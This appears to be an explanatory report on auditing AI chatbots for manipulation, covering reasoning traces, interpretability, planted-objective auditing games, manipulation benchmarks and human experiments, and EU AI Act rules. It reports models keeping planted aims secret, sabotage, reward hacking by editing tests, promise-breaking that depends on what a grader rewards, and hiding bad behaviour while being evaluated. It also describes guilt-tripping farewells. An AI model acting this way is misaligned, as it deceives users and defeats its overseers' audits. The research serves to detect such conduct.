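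Because models leave so much out of their written reasoning, a mention of an aim is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 25% chance that a chatbot pleads with users to stay because it aims to keep them. If it has this aim, its reasoning might mention it in 40% of pleas, compared with 2% if it pleads only out of habit. One mention then raises the probability of the aim from 25% to 87%, while one transcript without a mention lowers it only to 17%. Many transcripts without a mention would be stronger evidence against the aim, unless this particular model never writes down such aims.

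Reasoning can also suggest an aim the model doesn't have. A model playing a jealous girlfriend may write "I can't let him go" in its reasoning as part of the role. Højmark and colleagues add that reasoning often doesn't closely match what the model finally does. An auditor could sensibly check whether the model's pleading changes when its stated reason no longer applies.

### Looking inside the network

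Some aims may leave traces in the network's activity without appearing in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite examples from Anthropic's reports. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, researchers also suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the pattern had influenced its behaviour.

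An auditor could try something similar with the companion chatbot: find a pattern that represents the user staying, then suppress it. If the pleas disappeared while the chatbot remained just as affectionate in other ways, this would be good evidence that it pleads because of the expected effect. The experiment would be hard, though, because the same pattern might also be involved in understanding the word "stay".

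Changing a model's internals can also make it report faults it does not have. In *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator a tool meant to make the models more honest. The altered models often reported false faults, and the investigator wasted time investigating these reports. With the tool, it identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% when it only chatted with the models.

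### Hunting for a planted aim

An audit of an ordinary chatbot's aims is hard to check because nobody knows for certain what those aims are. Researchers therefore plant an aim in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams who knew neither the aim nor how the model was trained then investigated it.

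The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This supports giving auditors more access, but four teams are a small sample, and they may have differed in skill. The training data also included documents describing the quirks of reward models, so a team that searched it could find the idea stated outright. A company whose chatbot learned to plead because pleading lengthened sessions would probably have no such documents.

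AI agents have since replayed the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Tools for examining the network and for searching the training data were both key to winning.

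*AuditBench* is less encouraging about internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models tried to make users emotionally attached to them, much as a companion chatbot might. The investigator reliably found this behaviour just by chatting, because it showed up in ordinary replies. The best tools overall generated many varied prompts, for example by having the model continue raw text, which raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58%. These tools required more control than a normal chat window offers, but no access to the network's internals. Tools that used internal access generally helped less.

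These results may conflict less than they seem to. Many of the models in *AuditBench* had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, and the text-continuation tool worked best on those. The tool may have worked partly by getting these models to reproduce what they had read, much as the teams in the earlier game searched the training data. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

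An auditor can also find a planted behaviour without learning whether the model has an aim. The list of behaviours in *AuditBench* says the model that encourages attachment "secretly wants" it, but a model that learned from example conversations might only be imitating them. The investigator succeeded if it described the behaviour correctly, so we can't tell from its success whether the model had system intent.

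An auditor must also avoid flagging harmless systems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent audit five models together. The pair identified the three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained those three models to hide their sabotage.

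### Changing what a model believes

An auditor who can train copies of a model can also change what the copies believe and see whether they act differently. Højmark and colleagues did this to test whether models were trying to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, or the people they were supposed to serve. These aims are usually impossible to tell apart, because a good grader rewards what people want.

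The researchers first used matters of taste, such as two equally good ways of building a list in a computer program: a loop, or a more compact form called a comprehension. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other learned the opposite. Then they measured how often each copy used comprehensions:

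preference for the grader = *R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

Here *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions. The score is positive for a model that serves its grader and negative for one that serves its users. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 29 percentage points on short tasks. It scored 83 after Redwood's training, in which it learned to edit the tests.

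The researchers taught both preferences at once because a model that learns only what graders like may infer that users like it too. They taught them through training rather than in a prompt because models can recognise a preference stated in a prompt as part of a test. When they tried stating one in a prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code in the users' style.

They also applied the method to honesty, using versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. This time they set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

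| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In the condition where it usually kept its promise, the later model would have looked very honest to an auditor who only observed its behavior, but its honesty seems to have depended largely on its estimate of what the grader wanted.

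To test a companion chatbot, an auditor could teach one copy that graders reward long sessions while users want quick goodbyes, and teach another the reverse. If the first copy pleaded with users to stay far more often, the pleading would depend on what the chatbot thought its grader wanted. This test is close to the counterfactual definitions of intention, which define intention by what a system would do if it expected its action to have a different result.

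If both copies pleaded equally often, the chatbot might be imitating novels, or it might be trying to keep users whether or not anyone rewards it for this. The auditor could test which by instead teaching one copy that users leave sooner after a plea. A chatbot imitating novels would probably go on pleading, while one trying to keep users should switch to something else.

The method has been more reliable at detecting some loyalties than others. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified each model's loyalty correctly. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think they had not trained that model thoroughly enough. They also had to adjust the fictional documents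 many times before the method worked well. If an auditor tried the method on an unfamiliar chatbot and found no effect, the chatbot might have no such aim, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In January 2026, outside evaluators typically saw only outputs. By the end of the year, two leading developers had given some of them internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them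 to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of the work, publication and disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will look at whether training encourages subversion and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. The same questions would be useful for a chatbot that pleads with users, but Apollo hasn't agreed to investigate that. Transluce's project addresses manipulation more directly. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded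 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. The review could show that a test for manipulation is poor, but it isn't a search for manipulation in a particular product.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the promise. A narrow scope is less of a problem if readers know about it, and Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could easily take "we found no subversion"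 to mean that the system is safe in general.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise earlier. An auditor working inside a company during development could investigate why a chatbot pleads by comparing versions saved before and after the company started rewarding long sessions. If pleading became far more common between those versions, the auditor would have much better evidence about its purpose than the finished model could provide.

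All of this access is voluntary, however, and an auditor who depends on it may hesitate to publish something that would lead the company to withdraw it. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring its platforms. In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platforms' data.

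### What full access could settle about manipulation

An auditor with all of a companion app's records and its model could investigate each of the four explanations for the guilt message.

| Possible explanation | What the auditor could do | What might still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered it | Read the instructions, then remove them and repeat the conversation | The order may be vague, or the model may have pleaded anyway |
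| Training rewarded longer sessions | Compare versions from before and after that training | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| The model imitated human dialogue | Check whether it pleaded before any such reward | Later training may have preserved the habit because it worked |
| The model planned it | Read its reasoning, and change its beliefs about whether pleading works | It may leave out its reasons, or the new beliefs may not take hold |

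Often more than one explanation would be true, and the auditor could estimate how much each contributed. If removing the operator's instructions cut pleading from 40% of goodbyes to 30%, the instructions would account for only a quarter of the pleading. The company would then need to change the model as well as the instructions.

This would still not show whether the system meant to make users feel guilty or only to keep them talking, and that difference matters under Noggle's definition. A model may have no separate representation of guilt for an auditor to find.

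More evidence could establish whether WhatsApp's chatbot followed the instruction about regulators, but it would not settle whether a rule against manipulative AI should cover the operator's aim, the chatbot's aim or both.

An auditor would have to study users to learn their state of mind, because that information is not in the company's files or the model's network.

Finally, the evidence may be spread over several companies. The operator of a companion app may rent its model from a developer such as OpenAI. An assessor at the developer can examine the model and its training but may never see the operator's instruction to keep users talking. An auditor at the app company can read that instruction but may lack access to the model's internals, so the two would have to share their findings to learn why the chatbot begged someone to stay.

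## What have tests of manipulative techniques and effects found?

An auditor who can't find out why a chatbot begs users to stay can still count how often it begs and measure whether the begging works. A system's *propensity* is how often it uses *manipulative cues*, which are recognisable techniques in an output, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. Its *efficacy* is how far its outputs change people's beliefs or behaviour. Auditors measure efficacy by comparing people who talked to the system with a control group who did something else.

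Counting the manipulative cues an AI system uses is much easier than running an experiment to measure how it changes people, because counting needs no volunteers. But the evidence so far suggests that the count doesn't predict these changes very well, so it would be a weak substitute for the experiment in an audit.

### Counting techniques in outputs

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, the newest from 2024, with 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", or designs that steer users against their own intentions. On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern being tested, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The most common pattern, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. In 77% of the relevant replies, the model tried to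 befriend the user, often by misrepresenting what it was. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13%.

The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies are manipulative. One of the categories, willingness to produce harmful content such as advice on committing a crime, need not involve manipulating the user. A model that is bad at summarising will also score high on another, sneaking.

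*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer exchanges, giving each a hidden target to pursue and a description of the user's weaknesses. Each model had 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played the user. A separate GPT-4o judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, significantly above the other nine. All four are highly capable, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored much lower. No model ever flatly denied something the user remembered. The models relied more on excessive empathy and on pretending to be neutral.

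The scores measure what models do when told to steer a user, not how often they do it unprompted. The judge was also primed to find manipulation. It was instructed to score even subtle signs and not to "give 0 lightly", and it could read each model's private notes on strategy, which an auditor with access only to outputs could not.

*CogManip* found that higher manipulation scores went with much lower user resistance (a correlation of −0.89). This tells us very little about effects on people, because each user was a language model instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot touched on a weakness, and the same judge rated both manipulation and resistance.

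### How well do judges agree?

Any count of cues depends on who decides what a cue is. Raw agreement between judges can mislead, because two people who each flag 90% of messages at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

People don't agree very well when they label manipulative techniques in AI output. For *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of language models as creative partners, three researchers looked for five dark patterns in 24 outputs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had two trained raters name the tactic in 98 turns of conversation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers labelled 100 chatbot replies and then compared their labels with a language model's.

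| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Three researchers | 0.39 on average, from 0.11 for sycophancy to 0.63 for policing the user's tone |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained raters | 0.47 on the tactic used, 0.61 on how manipulative a conversation was |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Two researchers | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | A language model and the researchers | 0.01 to 0.11 |
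| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | A language model and experts, on hard cases | 0.15 |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Laypeople and experts, on hard cases | −0.05 |

The kappa of 0.11 for sycophancy makes the agreement look worse than it was. The three researchers found sycophancy in nearly every output, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement.

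Google DeepMind's automated judge, the language model in the second-to-last row, was right about 95% of the time on examples that experts considered clear, but on a harder set it matched the labels of two laypeople only 57% of the time. The DeepMind researchers find it somewhat reassuring that experts sided with the judge more often than with laypeople. But a score of 0.15 is barely better than chance, and the experts labelled only a small sample.

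Yue and colleagues report a correlation of 0.459 between their judge's scores and those of human annotators, which means the judge's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. They had first rescaled the human scores, because some annotators used nearly the whole range and others only a small part of it. Judges may also be biased towards related models. Kran and colleagues used three language models as judges, and Gemini rated the Gemini models' replies as less biased towards Google's products than the other two judges did.

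If manipulation has no sharp boundary, as Cohen argues, some of this disagreement will remain however well researchers train the judges. An auditor can still use an imperfect judge to compare two versions of a chatbot, provided the judge is equally strict with both. Reporting that a chatbot "manipulates in 30% of replies" is much riskier, since another reasonable judge might arrive at 10%.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

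The largest study to measure both cues and effects is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from March 2026. It involved 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each considered a question about public policy, finance or health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.

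Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, people read cards with arguments for one side.
- In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
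- In the "explicit steering" condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

After at least five exchanges, or after the cards, people gave their view again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their payment to a cause, or staking a bonus on their chosen fund. The causes, funds and health products were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

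Among people who began on the opposite side, these percentages ended up on the side the cards or the model promoted:

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance. On health, it did significantly better than the cards only when instructed to manipulate. This may be partly because the health cards quoted reviews from focus groups, which people seem to have found unusually convincing, so the baseline was harder to beat. People also found the model more repetitive on health than on the other topics.

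Effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy task, 12% of people who read the cards donated some of their payment, compared with 15% in both groups that talked to the model, a difference that was not significant. In the finance task, 52% of those who read the cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% in the other two groups. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States, so an audit in one country may be a poor guide to effects in another.

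The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their automated judge only on that topic. The model used at least one of eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Despite this more than threefold difference, the two versions changed almost the same proportion of minds (49% and 46%), and the difference was not significant.

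Instructions to manipulate did help in some ways on the other topics. They raised the share of people who switched sides on health from 41% to 55%, and in finance they made the model better at strengthening preferences people already had. But nobody counted cues in those conversations, and the instructions may have changed more than the cues. On health, for instance, people thought the model was more knowledgeable when it had instructions to manipulate.

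Results for individual cues were mixed. People were more likely to change their minds in conversations where the model disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. But the model may have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, so guilt trips don't necessarily backfire. The researchers also looked at many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance.

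Cue counts also depend on who is talking to the model. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a cue rose from 8.8% to 22.3% without instructions to manipulate, and from 30.3% to 64.5% with such instructions. The researchers think real and simulated people probably converse differently. An auditor who relies on simulated users could therefore rank two systems correctly but badly overstate how often each one manipulates people.

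### Changes in belief that detectors miss

Shen and colleagues tested the link between cues and effects within individual conversations. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as promoting risky investments, while others had a benign one or none.

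Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it promoted, though the paper does not specify which other group they were compared with.

The researchers then ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation on all the conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores barely correlated with how far people's ratings moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

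This is strong evidence against using these tools to predict effects, but the comparison put them at a slight disadvantage. It measured the size of the change but not its direction, so a person who reacted against a guilt trip counted the same as one who gave in. People's ratings also vary randomly, which weakens any correlation.

The transcripts did contain some information about effects. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict each person's final rating, the predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The models had each person's starting rating, which probably helped, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. Even so, asking a model to predict a conversation's effect on someone seems more useful than asking it which tactics the conversation contains.

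### Changing one thing at a time

The best way to find out whether a technique works is to vary it and keep everything else the same. De Freitas and colleagues did this for farewells. Their audit counted tactics in real apps, and their experiments randomly assigned people to receive the same kinds of message. When people stayed longer after a plea than after a plain goodbye, the difference could be attributed to the plea. DeepMind's correlations for fear and guilt can't establish cause in this way, because the model's outputs, rather than random assignment, determined when those techniques appeared.

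Across experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Time on the app is therefore an ambiguous measure, because it doesn't distinguish users who stay to scold the chatbot from users who like it. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others.

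De Freitas and colleagues also found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If farewells were about as common on the apps in their audit, and 37.4% of them received a manipulative reply, users would encounter such a reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The heaviest users would encounter more, because more than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

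A different approach is to leave the technique in place and tell people about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the interface labelled the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives as they appeared. Those who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on average, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

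This is close to the test that the hidden-influence account of manipulation suggests, and much of the chatbot's influence seems to have depended on people not recognising it. However, no group talked to an honest chatbot with similar warnings, and people might discount any advice labelled manipulative, including good advice. The labels were also unusually accurate, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. The researchers had tried labelling replies with a language model that read only the text, but abandoned it after the poor agreement shown in the table.

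### A large effect can come from good arguments

Suppose a chatbot shifts voters' support for a planned railway by ten points. An auditor who measures only the size of that shift cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a corruption scandal or clearly explained the budget to people who had never seen it.

This problem is common in research on political persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which found that chatbots' persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts their replies contained. Personalising the message had only small effects, and model size was not a main factor either. Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that chatbots swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Auditors who judged manipulation by effect size alone might therefore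 give the worst score to the most informative chatbot.

A reply full of facts can still be manipulative, because the facts may be false, or true but one-sided. To find out, the auditor has to check the claims and look for what the chatbot left out, or test whether people keep their new opinion after hearing the other side. These checks bring back questions about how the chatbot persuades people, which measuring effects seemed to avoid.

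DeepMind's results need the same caution. The researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it includes changes of mind that came from ordinary arguments. Comparing the two versions of the model is a better guide to what manipulative techniques add than comparing the model with the cards, which shows what a conversation adds to reading. The difference between the two versions was small on policy.

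### How many people does a test need?

Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

7.85 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ *d*²

*d* is the difference the auditor wants to detect, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the outcome in the two groups, which measure how much people differ from one another. The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% and 5%.

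Say that 10% of users stay for another ten minutes after a plain goodbye, and that a plea raises this to 13%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the auditor needs

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,800 people per group.

Now suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest. The average rise is only one point. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the variance is 900 in the control group. It is 949 in the other group, because a few people have moved a long way. The auditor needs

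7.85 × (900 + 949) ÷ 1² ≈ 15,000 people per group.

A study needs fewer people if it asks for their views both before and after the conversation, because changes in views usually vary less than the views themselves. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, which would reduce the number of people needed to about 8,000. That is still far more than most studies can recruit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calculated a required sample of about 130 people per group, based on an expected effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

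A study with a few hundred participants can easily miss influence that is severe but rare. Such influence is a realistic worry, since Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to single out a susceptible 2% of simulated users. Among ten million users, 2% is 200,000 people.

One remedy is to count large shifts instead of comparing averages. Suppose 3% of people in the control group move by 40 points or more for unrelated reasons, and 5% of those who talk to the chatbot do. About 1,500 people per group would then be enough to detect the difference. The auditor should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because an auditor who tries enough thresholds will probably find one that shows a difference by chance.

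Another remedy is to recruit the people most likely to be affected. If the chatbot would move 20% of very lonely users by 50 points, the average rise across all very lonely users would be ten points, and about 170 participants per group would be enough. But the auditor has to guess correctly that loneliness makes users susceptible.

The same calculation applies to DeepMind's finding about cues. In each of the two groups that talked to the model about policy, just over 500 people had started on the opposite side, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of at least about nine percentage points. The gap between 46% and 49% might be real, but testing that would take more than 4,000 people per group. The results give good reason to think that tripling the cues did not triple the effect, but they can't show that the extra cues had no effect.

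### What these tests miss

Slow effects are the hardest to detect. Shen and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers both measured beliefs straight after a single conversation. If a companion chatbot lowered a user's interest in seeing friends by a tenth of a point a day, the drop would reach 36 points over a year. To detect a single day's effect, an auditor would need about 760,000 people per group, even if the changes had a standard deviation of only 22 points. Following a smaller group for the whole year would be far easier, though some people would drop out and the company might replace the model several times.

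Laboratory conditions could also make effects look larger or smaller than they would be in ordinary life. DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window to look anything up, while someone investing real savings might search for the fund or ask a relative who works in a bank. Participants' opinions about fictitious funds and supplements were also presumably easier to change than long-held convictions. But they had known the chatbot for only a few minutes, which may have made it less persuasive. Ethical rules also prevent researchers from causing serious harm in order to measure it. The DeepMind researchers list companionship and romance among the settings they have not tested, so their results reveal little about how people would respond to a plea from a chatbot they love.

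Cue counts also miss any technique that isn't on their list. DeepMind's judge looked for eight techniques, and Yue and colleagues' judge looked for 15. Kran and colleagues tried nine patterns and kept six, and they acknowledge that their list leaves out nagging and "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. One of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues recorded, "By the way I took a selfie today", works by arousing curiosity, which doesn't clearly fit any of DeepMind's eight cues. Those cues include guilt, fear and false promises.

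Omissions are even harder for a judge to detect. If a support chatbot never mentions the cheaper plan, each of its replies may be polite and accurate, with no phrase to flag. An experiment could compare what its customers pay with what customers pay after talking to a chatbot that lists every plan. This could detect the omission even if nobody had anticipated it, though the auditor would have to think of measuring customers' bills.

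## Which criteria do laws and AI developers' rules use?

Legislators have had to write rules about manipulation without an agreed definition of it. Many of these rules mix criteria, and the European Union's AI Act uses all three in one sentence. AI developers' rules for their own models refer to a model's reasons much more freely than laws do.

### The EU ban, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the objective or effect of the techniques is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35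 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this sentence. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. Under them, a system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm.

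| Clause | Kind of criterion | The companion chatbot's guilt message |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Process, and perhaps intent | "I exist solely for you" is false if the user takes it literally, and the plea plays on guilt |
| The objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | Intent or effect | The user meant to leave and stayed |
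| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Process | Doubtful for a user who knows how such apps work, more plausible for a lonely 15-year-old |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Effect | Twenty lost minutes are almost certainly not enough |

Because of the criterion in the last row, an auditor could prove that an app manipulates its users without showing that it breaks the law. The Commission treats short-lived, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often. It also considers how many people a system harms, how vulnerable they are and how the effects add up. A plea that keeps someone awake for one night wouldn't count as significant, but a plea every night for a year might. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and so risks harm as serious as suicidal behaviour.

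### Manipulation that nobody intended

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered only systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text refers to "the objective, or the effect", which seems to make intent optional, although it also includes the word "purposefully", which seems to require intent.

The European Commission reconciles the two by separating purpose from human intention. It counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The ban can apply even if no human intended the system to manipulate or harm anyone. A system might have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people rating its answers preferred those that used them.

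The Commission similarly interprets the next clause as allowing the objective of distorting behaviour to belong to the company that supplies the system, the business that uses it, or the system itself. It relies on the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" and appears alongside the ban in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. Either a company's intent to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it satisfies this clause.

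The effect doesn't need to have happened yet, but there must be enough evidence that it is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what people know about the system's influence in real life. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to keep people healthy. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise without rest or water, the ban can apply even though the provider didn't intend this.

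The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, the Commission says that a chatbot that sometimes invents facts may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health advice.

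It is hard to say what "incidental" excludes. An operator's order to send the guilt message is clearly a purpose. The system's implicit objectives could include a plan by the model to keep the user online, or a habit that training selected because it kept people talking. Imitation seems most likely to count as incidental, since a model that pleads only because characters in novels do has no system intent. But the Commission specifically mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, so the ban could cover imitation too.

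The distinction may be about frequency. Pleading in 40% of a chatbot's goodbyes would then count as manipulative, whatever caused it, while pleading once in 10,000 goodbyes would count as accidental. An auditor could apply this test by counting pleas without knowing their cause, but the Commission doesn't state it. The exception also depends on whether the company took adequate precautions, which is a question about the designers' negligence.

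### Does "purposefully" require intent after all?

A company facing a large fine would probably argue for a stricter reading. Its lawyers could point out that "purposefully" describes the technique, while "objective, or the effect" describes the distortion of behaviour. The ban would then require someone to use a manipulative technique on purpose, but not to intend its effect on people's decisions. Otherwise the word "purposefully" would seem to add nothing. The European Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

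The AI Act's preamble states that the provider or user of a system need not have intended significant harm. This gives slight support to the view that they need not have chosen the technique deliberately, but people can use a technique on purpose without wanting to hurt anyone. A stronger argument for that view is that requiring a deliberate choice would reward companies for not reading the messages their software selects.

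The phrase "objectively aim" offers a position in between. The purpose of a fake countdown clock on a shopping site is to hurry people, regardless of who installed it or why. We can recognise that purpose from the clock's design and from how people usually use such clocks. Similarly, in the functional account of system intent, a habit's purpose comes from how it arose.

This works well for familiar techniques but is less clear for a new sentence written by a language model. "I'll be here if you need me" could be kindness to someone grieving or a way to keep someone using the app when they are trying to cut back. An auditor would have to look at when the chatbot says it, and might find that it appears mainly when people mention deleting their accounts.

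The Commission thus reads "purposefully" as reintroducing a requirement of purpose, but not of a human state of mind. An auditor could document how often the technique appears, check whether it depends on the user leaving, and measure its effect on volunteers, without needing internal emails showing intent. But the company could reply that the behaviour was incidental and that it had taken precautions, and most of the evidence on precautions would be in its own files. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect conclusions about cause, but doesn't specify whether that should help or hurt the company's case.

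The Commission's guidelines include one way to defeat an audit among their examples of deceptive techniques: a system detects that it is being evaluated, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The ban may apply to such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely.

### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists 11 changes, none of which affects Article 5(1)(a). Two of the changes add bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

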